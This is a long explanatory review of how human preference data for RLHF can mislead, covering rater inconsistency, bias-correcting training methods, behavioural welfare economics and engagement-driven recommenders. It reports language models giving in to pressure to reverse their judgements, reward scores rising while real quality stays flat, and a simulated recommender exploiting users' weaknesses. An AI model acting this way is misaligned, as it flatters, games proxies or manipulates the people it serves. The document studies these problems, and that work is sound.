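The 91% does not measure how often ratings are wrong, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work and the participants' original choices may have been sound. The page also displayed only one answer, so participants had to remember what they had just read to notice the swap. Many did remember something, since in 69 cases (34.5%) the reasons they gave fitted the answer they had really chosen. In another 71 cases (35.5%), the reasons were too vague to fit either answer in particular, such as "Good response. I like it". In 42 cases (21%), the reasons clearly fitted the swapped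 answer.

Even so, someone who defends the opposite choice a moment later probably didn't hold the original preference firmly. The result also suggests that asking raters to justify their choices is a poor check on quality. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Language models can replace human raters, but they can be misled about their choices and pressured into changing them. Wu had 15 models choose between answers, then calmly told each one that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. In another test, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model gave in 91% of the time.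 None of the 15 is among today's leading models, so newer ones may do better.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Wu reversed the labels on a random share of the dataset's 160,800 training comparisons, trained reward models of two sizes, and measured the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in a separate test set. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved this gap for the model with 86 million parameters, and reversing about 33% halved it for the model with 2 billion.

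Some shrinkage follows directly from the two-option formula. If one answer is 2 points better, raters pick it 88% of the time. Reversing 16.3% of the labels at random lowers that to 0.88 × 0.837 + 0.12 × 0.163 = 76%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points. With enough data, the better answer would still get the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels were reversed. Random reversals therefore make raters look less reliable, as a lower β would.

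This also explains why accuracy, the usual quality check, reveals so little. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. In the smaller model, it fell by just 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30% were wrong.

Errors do more damage when they fall on close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps, the signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters are more likely to be unsure about close calls, so random reversals probably understate the harm from real errors.

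In a last test, a language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Wu used each reward model to pick the best answer, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, picking the best of 64 was no better than picking at random, as expected, since such labels carry no information. But the scores from the reward model trained on those labels still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. That model also tended to give longer answers higher scores.

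### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same thing twice. In PRISM, where people score AI answers, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request to an AI is, they compared scores for requests that had the same meaning but different wording. About 29% of these differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another.

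To find out why raters contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues read 44 cases in which a rater had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that in 25 cases the rater had no real preference to report. For example, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, the rater could reasonably see the answer in more than one way. A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because the rater saw it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion, and one looked like a real opinion that was still forming.

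These proportions describe only contradictory ratings. They also depend on the researchers' view of what a person could plausibly care about. If the rater was comparing each greeting with other greetings, for example, all three scores might have made sense.

Inconsistent raters affect the overall results because they tend to be more lenient. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

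The new verdicts may not be better. Someone who scores every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between inconsistency and tolerance may come from the scale itself. And if inconsistent raters are more tolerant, removing them also removes a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that personal characteristics, including demographics and political views, explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person.

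In a small additional survey, participants rated requests with slightly different wordings, and about 13% gave inconsistent scores. The survey was not a controlled experiment, so it adds little to the evidence from the two datasets.

### What raters expect the AI to do

A rater with a clear, stable preference can still give misleading ratings because of a false belief about the AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. In their model, raters follow the two-option formula, but how much they value a video clip depends on how well they expect the car to drive in such situations and after the clip ends.

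Suppose the short road is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −100 if it goes over the edge, while the inland road is worth 5. A rater who thinks the car has a 1% chance of falling values the short road at 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 and prefers it. If the real chance is 10%, the short road is worth 9 − 10 = −1, and training on this preference teaches the car to take a bad risk. The rater's values and reasoning are fine, but the rater is wrong about the risk, much like someone who walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed.

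Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid with cliffs, using an agent that sometimes moved at random. When half its moves were random, training on ratings that allowed for this gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for ratings that assumed perfect control. But when only 10% of its moves were random, ratings that assumed perfect control did better, with an average return of 3.1 compared with 1.5.

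They then ran a study with people. Participants watched a simulated car drive well, watched it drift and crash, or saw no introductory video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips that showed faster or more cautious driving, all of it legal. After quality checks, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

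This study tested only driving, but ratings of chatbots could have the same problem. For example, a rater who thinks an AI is good at medicine might reward a confident diagnosis. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters how the current AI behaves before they start rating. They warn that the examples have to be representative, because a developer could use selected clips to steer the ratings.

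### Random error, systematic bias and no settled preference

A single surprising rating could come from a slip, a bias or the lack of any real preference. Each needs a different remedy, and collecting more ratings corrects only for slips.

| Problem | If the same person rates again | Effect of adding more raters | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Ratings scatter around a stable preference | Errors average out | Collect more ratings |
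| Systematic bias | Ratings lean the same way each time | The lean remains | Model the bias, or remove its cause |
| No settled preference | Ratings depend on wording, order or mood | The average reflects how developers asked | Ask in several ways, or leave the question out |

Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers and each has a 45% chance of picking the worse one. If their errors are independent, the majority picks the better answer more than 99.9% of the time. But if the worse answer is longer, and a shared preference for longer answers raises each person's chance of picking it to 55%, the majority picks the worse answer about 99.9% of the time.

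*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this argument to working conditions. Raters who spend weeks on distressing material might come to prefer answers that offer quick emotional reassurance. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together, and checking whether they agree would not reveal the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to look for such a shift but have not yet tested for it.

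The lack of a settled preference does not always cause harm. If raters don't care which of two greetings is better and choose at random, the reward model correctly learns to score both about equally. But if raters with no opinion fall back on something irrelevant, such as which answer comes first, the reward model learns a preference that nobody has.

To tell these problems apart, developers have to ask the same person the same question again, preferably with the wording and order changed. Most RLHF datasets don't include repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to rely on accidental duplicates and similar requests. Even with repeats, the problems can be hard to distinguish. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, and that training on it can be reasonable.

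### Building prospect theory into training

Researchers have responded to raters' biases in two opposite ways. One is to build a model of biased perception into training, so that the AI learns to produce answers that people will perceive as good. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do this with prospect theory, the account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer, and it trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It scores each answer by how much more likely training has made it:

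r = log(probability of the answer under the new model / probability under the original model)

The perceived value of the answer then depends on whether people liked it:

value of a liked answer = weight × logistic(c × (r − reference point))

value of a disliked answer = weight × logistic(c × (reference point − r))

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the same S-shaped curve as in the two-option formula. The reference point is the average r of the answers the new model tends to give, and c sets how quickly the curve flattens. The training loss is the average of weight − value, so training makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely, relative to the reference point.

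As in prospect theory, changes matter less the further they are from the reference point. With c = 0.1 and a weight of 1, raising a liked answer from the reference point to 10 above it increases its value from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising it from 40 to 50 above adds only about 0.01. KTO could represent loss aversion by giving disliked answers a larger weight than liked ones, but by default it gives both a weight of 1.

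Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO (direct preference optimization), a standard method that learns from pairs of answers. For KTO, they split the pairs into separate liked and disliked answers, yet it still did about as well as DPO or better with models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Human judges preferred the KTO model's answer to the one in the dataset in 73% of 214 comparisons, against 62% for DPO.

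They also changed parts of the formula to see which ones mattered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Training method | School mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, disliked answers count twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
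| KTO, liked answers count twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The reference point and the curve both helped, but loss aversion did not. Giving disliked answers twice the weight made the model much worse at reasoning. If KTO worked because it matched human perception, this change should have helped.

A better explanation may be that the curve protects the model from bad labels, because an example has almost no effect on training where the curve is flat. If someone accidentally gives a thumbs-up to an answer that the model has learned to avoid, the mistake barely changes the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this explanation themselves, and add that difficult examples the model needs to learn from can also have too little effect. They also prove that KTO has an advantage when raters disagree. If 51% prefer one answer and 49% the other,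 DPO at its usual setting can still leave the minority's choice more likely, provided the original model was at least 1.5 times as likely to give that answer as the other. KTO's updates move the model towards the majority's choice.

The tests are also weak evidence about psychology, because the right answer to a school mathematics problem doesn't depend on how people perceive gains and losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a value function based on gambles is "almost certainly different" from one that describes how people judge text.

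KTO leaves out the half of prospect theory that describes how people misjudge probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add it in *Humanline*. Training usually works better when the model keeps generating new answers for feedback than when it learns from a fixed collection. They argue this is because new answers are closer to what people think the model is likely to say. If so, a developer could get the same benefit from a fixed collection by using it in a way that imitates human perception.

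Humanline makes two changes to an existing training method. It regularly updates the model used for comparison, so that r measures recent changes instead of changes since training began. It also limits how much any one word or word fragment can affect training, by counting the ratio of its new probability to its old one as no less than 0.22 and no more than about 4.5. Liu and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind is a special case of sampling words according to the distorted probabilities in prospect theory.

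In instruction following, models trained on newly generated answers won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often against a strong competitor as models trained on a fixed collection. With Humanline, the fixed collection worked as well as new answers, and one of the methods ran more than six times faster. In mathematics, a small model that generated new answers 1/64 as often still solved 59% of test problems, the same as one that generated them at every step. But Humanline did not make up for poor data, and results were significantly worse with the quarter of the collection to which the original model gave the lowest probability.

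These results are useful for engineering but provide little evidence about human perception. Most of the improvement came from updating the comparison model, and only the limit on probability ratios represents how people misjudge probabilities. Developers had already used similar limits for years to keep training stable. In the instruction tests, a reward model scored the training answers and a language model judged the results, so nobody measured how people perceive what an AI is likely to say. Liu and colleagues assume that people misjudge this the same way they misjudge gambles, but acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong.

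Neither KTO nor Humanline removes a rater's bias from the data. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, both methods train the model to flatter.

### Giving suspect ratings less weight

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* treats bias as contamination. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that bias influenced a rating. The rationality parameter for that rating is then

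β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a rating with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The experiments used a sharper cut-off. With k = 30 and θ = 0.4, β drops from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so most ratings count either almost fully or hardly at all.

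Suppose three raters prefer an answer because of a bias, and a fourth prefers the correct answer. If β is 1 for everyone, the best-fitting scores put the biased answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. If the judge sets β at 0.05 for the three biased ratings and 0.95 for the other, the correct answer leads by about 2.5 points. If the judge doesn't notice the bias, the biased answer stays 1.1 points ahead.

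Lowering β for every rater is worse than leaving it unchanged. If the judge treats all four raters as equally unreliable and sets β at 0.5, the biased answer's lead doubles to 2.2, because the same three-to-one majority now implies a larger gap. In one of the paper's experiments, a version that assessed only the question, and not each rating, led to 9% correct answers, no better than a fixed β.

The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal biases. BRU has 205 questions about eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 questions about 29 biases. One question is the well-known Linda problem, which describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many people pick the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. The researchers simulated the ratings rather than collecting them from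 people, usually with three biased ratings for every correct one.

On CogBias, the language model answered 42% of questions correctly before this training. The table gives its results afterwards.

| Biased ratings for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, training magnified the bias in the ratings. Three-quarters of the ratings favoured the biased answer, but the trained model gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time because it learned to produce whichever answer had the higher score. On BRU, varying β raised the share of correct answers from about 10% to 49%. This was 8 points higher than before training, but with only 21 test questions, that 8-point difference could be due to chance. Training on CogBias did not noticeably harm the model's performance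 on a separate test of truthfulness.

The method works only for biases that the judge can recognise. On CogBias, the judge was more than 85% accurate for 21 types of bias, and for all of these the model improved by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. For four other types, the judge was little better than chance, and the model improved by at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias to check whether the judge's estimates were systematically backwards, and reversed them if so. A developer could not do this for a bias that nobody has identified.

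A harder problem is that every question in these tests has an answer the researchers could treat as correct, while many questions people ask chatbots do not. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business, and raters prefer the answer that advises against it. A judge might attribute this to loss aversion and give their ratings less weight, or it might decide that the raters simply care about security. It would then be deciding what people ought to want, with no answer key to check its decision against. The paper acknowledges this risk of paternalism, but argues that the method intervenes only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational.

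A training method that fully followed prospect theory would give extra weight to the losses these raters fear, while a judge that treats loss aversion as a bias would discount their ratings. Neither set of experiments can show which approach is right.

### Whose interest raters have in mind

Raters may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Asking the same person twice won't reveal this, because each rater may answer consistently.

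Rating instructions often leave unclear whose interests should count. Wu's participants were asked to choose the better answer, and KTO's human judges the more appropriate one. Raters could take either instruction to mean the answer that is better for themselves, for the person who asked, or for everyone the answer affects.

Suppose a user wants help writing a complaint to get a refund that the shop does not owe. One answer is a persuasive letter, and the other is a polite refusal. Compared with the refusal, the letter raises the user's utility by 3 and lowers the shop's by 4. At a β of 1, raters who think only of the user prefer the letter 95% of the time. Raters who count the shop's interests equally see the letter as worse by 1 and prefer it 27% of the time. If half the raters read the question each way, they prefer the letter in 61% of comparisons overall, and the reward model scores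 it 0.45 points higher, which matches neither group's view. That difference would change if the developer recruited a different mix of raters or reworded the instructions, even if nobody's values changed.

Neither KTO nor a varying β solves this problem, because both groups of raters are unbiased. KTO would favour the majority's choice, and a judge looking for bias should find none. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that a model trained to be more helpful may benefit one person at the expense of society.

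Developers could instead ask raters separately which answer is better for the user and which is better for the other people it affects. If they also asked which answer is better overall, they could estimate each rater's altruism weight, w, because the letter's overall advantage would be 3 − 4w. A rater who is indifferent between the two answers would put a weight of 0.75 on the shop's interests.

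## Which departures from rational choice are mistakes: arguments and field evidence

An AI that corrects for people's biases needs a standard for what counts as a bias. The impossibility proof showed that behaviour alone cannot supply that standard, so a judge that discounts suspect ratings has to get it from somewhere else. Economists face the same problem when they recommend policies for people who choose inconsistently. Behavioural welfare economics is the field that deals with this problem, and "welfare" here means how well things go for a person.

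*How are preferences revealed* distinguishes the tastes that would explain a person's actions from the person's actual interests. It names five circumstances in which the two are likely to differ: when people go along with a default, face complex options, have little experience with the options, are being marketed to, or face costs and benefits that arrive at different times. This list helps an analyst decide which choices to examine, but not which ones to overrule.

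Suppose Ana makes three choices that an economist might question. She enters the competition from the earlier overconfidence example, believing her chance of winning is 40% when it is 20%. One evening she orders a salad for the next day's lunch, but at lunchtime she buys a doughnut instead. And she turns down a coin toss that would win her $150 or lose her $100, because losses weigh more than twice as heavily on her as gains. An adviser has pointed out that the toss would gain her $25 on average. She understands this, thinks it over and still refuses.

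### Respecting choices unless there is evidence of error

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without making any claim about what people really want. Under their rule, the salad is better for Ana than the doughnut if she never chooses the doughnut when she could have the salad. If she chooses the salad in some situations and the doughnut in others, the rule ranks neither above the other. The situations can differ in ways that should not matter to someone choosing on her behalf, such as which option is the default. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking has no cycles and that no other rule that respects every choice can rank more pairs of options.

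An analyst can draw more conclusions about what people want by disregarding some of their choices. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice when there is evidence that the person misperceived the options, for example because of a lapse of attention or memory. They call such a choice a mistake if it contradicts the choices the person makes when there is no such problem. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Ignoring that choice doesn't impose anyone else's values on the visitors, because they avoid cars whenever they notice them.

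The evidence can also come from neuroscience. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that after repeated use of a drug, cues associated with it disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards. They therefore put more trust in choices users make away from those cues.

### Finding mistakes in people's bets

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that behaviour can reveal both mistakes and preferences if the analyst makes a few modest assumptions. Suppose someone sees a fair coin land on heads six times, and an experimenter then offers her a bet on the next toss. She bets on tails, even though a correct bet on tails gives her only a 45% chance of winning $1, while a correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance.

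It is much more plausible that she believes tails is "due", an error known as the gambler's fallacy, than that she likes money more when a coin lands on tails. Knowing about this error helps the analyst infer what she wants. If she asks for blueberries if the coin lands on tails and huckleberries if it lands on heads, she probably prefers blueberries, because she has asked for them on the result she expects.

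This method assumes that she values money equally whichever way the coin lands, which cannot be tested from her choices. Köszegi and Rabin reply that ordinary economics also relies on untestable assumptions. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might, in principle, be happier if another person imposed the death on her without asking. Her choices could not rule this out, because they cover only situations in which she gets to choose. In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), they conclude that even unlimited data on perfectly rational choices could never show which situations make people better off.

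### The objection that there is no rational self to recover

Many behavioural economists want to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that economists describe the shell's biases in detail but take the inner agent's rationality for granted and don't explain its psychology.

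Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then asked whether they would sell it for those sums. Students in both groups went home with either the mug or the money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 among choosers and $7.12 among sellers. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no correct value for an economist to recover.

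They find the same difficulty in a study of workers who chose snacks for the following week. More workers picked unhealthy snacks when they chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, whatever time the snack was due to arrive. The time of the decision is a bad reason to prefer an unhealthy snack next week, but that does not make a healthy one the correct choice.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, when energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers pay more than they need to. These tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of how anyone sees them, and it is safe to assume that people would rather pay less.

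The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended the reconstruction of preferences in a 2012 book, replied that reconstructing them does not require an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges harm it, but who sometimes binges and regrets it every time. These facts are enough to conclude that she would choose fruit if she were fully rational, whatever mental process produces her choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise, but they maintain their objection.

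Hausman's reply works best if "rational" describes how well a person's beliefs, wishes and intentions fit together, as some philosophers use the word. Nothing inside the woman then has to produce the rational preference. But fit alone cannot settle the value of the mug, because a student could become equally consistent by lowering their selling price or by raising the price at which they would choose the money. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement among economists to a choice between two principles. Economists who insist that the mug has one value in every context have to overrule some of the students' choices, while those who defer to the students have to accept two values.

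### A false belief, a temptation and a dislike of losses

Ana's decision to enter the competition is the easiest of her three choices to judge. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard it because she misunderstood the odds. Köszegi and Rabin could have her bet on the result, which would show that she thinks the chance is 40%. Infante and colleagues' exception for energy tariffs seems to apply too, since the true odds don't depend on how she sees them. She might still enter for fun, but an AI could find that out by telling her the real odds and letting her decide.

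Lapses of self-control, such as eating the doughnut, are harder to classify as mistakes. Köszegi and Rabin describe a person who bets that she will exercise, would commit herself to exercise if she could, and then always watches television. We can infer from her lost bets that she overestimates her self-control, but not that television is worse for her.

In another of Köszegi and Rabin's examples, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics and wants to commit to this, but asks for them during labour. Two theories could explain her mistaken prediction. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case the later choice is better for her, or she may have had a considered preference and given way under pressure, in which case the earlier choice is better. They suggest looking for other behaviour for which the two theories make different predictions.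 For instance, a woman who has been through labour before should find the pain easier to imagine, so if she makes the same plan again, lack of imagination is a less likely explanation.

Bernheim and Rangel would keep both of Ana's lunch choices. They note that some people trust the choice made in advance, because temptation has not yet set in, and others trust the choice made in the moment, because only then does a person properly appreciate the pleasure. But an analyst who stays neutral can conclude very little about long-term decisions. Suppose Ana gives everything after today 5% less weight than today, with no further discounting. If the analyst respects every choice she could make in every possible sequence of daily decisions, a benefit tomorrow is clearly better than one worth 100 to her today only if it is worth more than about 105. A benefit in 30 days would have to be worth more than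 about 466, because the discount compounds as if she applied it again each day.

Bernheim and Rangel can reduce this ambiguity by using only the choices in which Ana commits to a complete plan. For ordinary decisions about spending and saving, the best plan is then the one she would make on the first day. They admit that other ways of narrowing the evidence have problems. For example, siding with whatever a person chooses most often requires a way to count situations, and people may think most clearly in a rare situation.

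Ana has no false belief about the odds when she refuses the coin toss, so under Köszegi and Rabin's method her refusal counts as a mistake only if she is wrong about something else, such as how long a $100 loss would upset her. Bernheim and Rangel would ask whether she chooses differently when the same toss is described differently. If she has $1,000, she might refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $150 but accept an even chance of ending up with $900 or $1,150. Both descriptions are accurate, so neither choice automatically takes priority. If she has compared the two descriptions and still refuses, an analyst could reasonably set aside her earlier acceptance on the grounds that she had not noticed they were the same toss.

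Economists have to call Ana's refusal a mistake only if they assume that a rational Ana would weigh gains and losses equally. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed something close to this for professionals, such as doctors, who choose on a client's behalf. The professional uses prospect theory to describe the client's choices, then makes recommendations from a model without loss aversion. This is sensible for a client who would reject their loss aversion on reflection, but Ana has reflected on hers and keeps it.

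### What Twitter users engage with and what they say they want

Every time social media companies rank posts, they have to decide whether to trust people's behaviour as a guide to what they want. In early 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether the algorithm showed users the tweets they said they wanted.

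They recruited 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The table compares the algorithm's choices with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

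| Measure | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose to those they would have seen without it, but the reverse was true of political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm catered more to people's behavior than to their stated preferences, particularly in politics.

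The comparison with recent tweets rules out one alternative explanation, that users saw angry tweets only because they chose to follow angry people. But the differences in what people wanted were small, and the study compared the two lists at only one point in time. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas someone scrolling can skip most.

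### Why stated preferences are not automatically the true ones

Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each person, made up of the ten tweets the person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 collected. This list contained less anger and more happiness than the algorithm's list. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side.

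This result suggests that reflection may not make people more open-minded. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, it is not merely an impulse that users would disown. However, their pool of tweets was small, and users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them.

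Survey answers can be biased too. Participants who rated 20 tweets may have got tired, and some may have said what they thought a sensible person should want. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgements of their own happiness depend on what they happen to be thinking about. People can also give confident reasons for a choice they never made, as the study of swapped AI answers showed.

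Clicks and survey answers are most useful when an analyst knows what could distort each of them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) cites a field experiment in which some people clicked on more links because they could not find what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would make the search harder. Asking these users whether they were satisfied would correct the misleading impression their clicks give, because they have no reason to misreport their satisfaction and the extra clicks have another obvious cause.

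### How a well-meaning platform can serve temptation

A company can make this mistake even if it doesn't put profit before its users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

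In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. The forward-looking side decides whether to visit the platform, and at first gets an average value v from each item. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive side may keep the user there. The probability that an item triggers this impulse is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth W. For someone who visits,

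average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The left part of each formula covers the items the user wants, and the right part covers the items after that. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Average items | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
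| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that sees users go from 5 items to 10 cannot tell whether it has doubled their benefit or eliminated it. If the platform makes the content more moreish than in the last row, the user's forward-looking side expects a loss and the user quits. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

Removing all temptation can also be wrong, because moreish content is often more enjoyable. Suppose an item's value in the starting example is 2 plus 0.8 times its moreishness. The user's benefit then peaks at 6, when p is 0.5. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.9, where the user consumes nearly 14 items per visit and gets no benefit.

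These results depend on Kleinberg and colleagues' decision to treat the forward-looking side's preferences as the person's actual ones and the impulsive side as an obstacle. This is close to the view that Infante and colleagues reject. A user who thinks an aimless hour of videos was a good evening would not accept the zero in the last row, and the model cannot represent that opinion. The model does show precisely how much can go wrong if the forward-looking side is right.

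### The risks of correcting too much, too little or for the wrong purpose

An AI that corrects too much becomes paternalistic, overriding people for their own supposed good. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child is not mistaken about how enjoyable chocolate is. Calling an adult's choice a mistake can make overruling them sound like helping them get what they want.

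The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and customers tend to take what they see first. If customers have no firm preference before they see the counter, the manager cannot give them what they would have chosen anyway. An AI that lists lunch options for Ana is in the same position. The argument supports letting the AI put the salad first, since Ana can still choose the doughnut, but it does not support leaving the doughnut off the list.

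Köszegi and Rabin warn that policies that help people with one bias, and do little harm to rational people, may hurt people with other biases. Suppose an AI holds Ana to the salad she ordered the night before. This helps her if her problem is temptation and makes no difference if she would have eaten the salad anyway. But if her mistake was to order after a large dinner, when she could not imagine being hungry, the AI leaves her hungry all afternoon.

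Bernheim and Rangel reserve stronger intervention for people whose choices are nearly all unreliable, such as those with severe dementia. Even then, they would use the choices of similar people with sound judgement to estimate what the person would have chosen, instead of substituting the adviser's own preferences.

Correcting too little also harms people. An AI that learns only from what Ana eats for lunch will have a doughnut waiting for her every day, and she will find it harder to choose the salad than if she had no AI.

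A system that models biases in order to correct them also learns how to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that a person might enjoy, such as its story, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches the whole video depends equally on both, but only the enjoyable features benefit the user:

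P(watches to the end) = e^(−(mismatch with tastes + mismatch with weaknesses))

benefit of watching = 10 − 100 × mismatch with tastes

A benefit of zero means the video was no better than whatever the user would have done instead. Suppose one video has mismatches of 0.05 with the user's tastes and 0.8 with their weaknesses. The user would gain 5 from it but has only a 43% chance of finishing it. A second video has mismatches of 0.12 and 0.1. The user would lose 2 from it but has an 80% chance of finishing it, and the recommender picks it.

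When the recommender knew both the tastes and the weaknesses, users finished about 77% of its videos and lost about 2.4 on average. When a system with the same knowledge picked the video that best matched their tastes, they finished only 46% but gained about 3. The size of the loss depends on the chosen formula. Replacing the 10 with 15 would turn the loss into a gain, but the gap between the two systems would remain.

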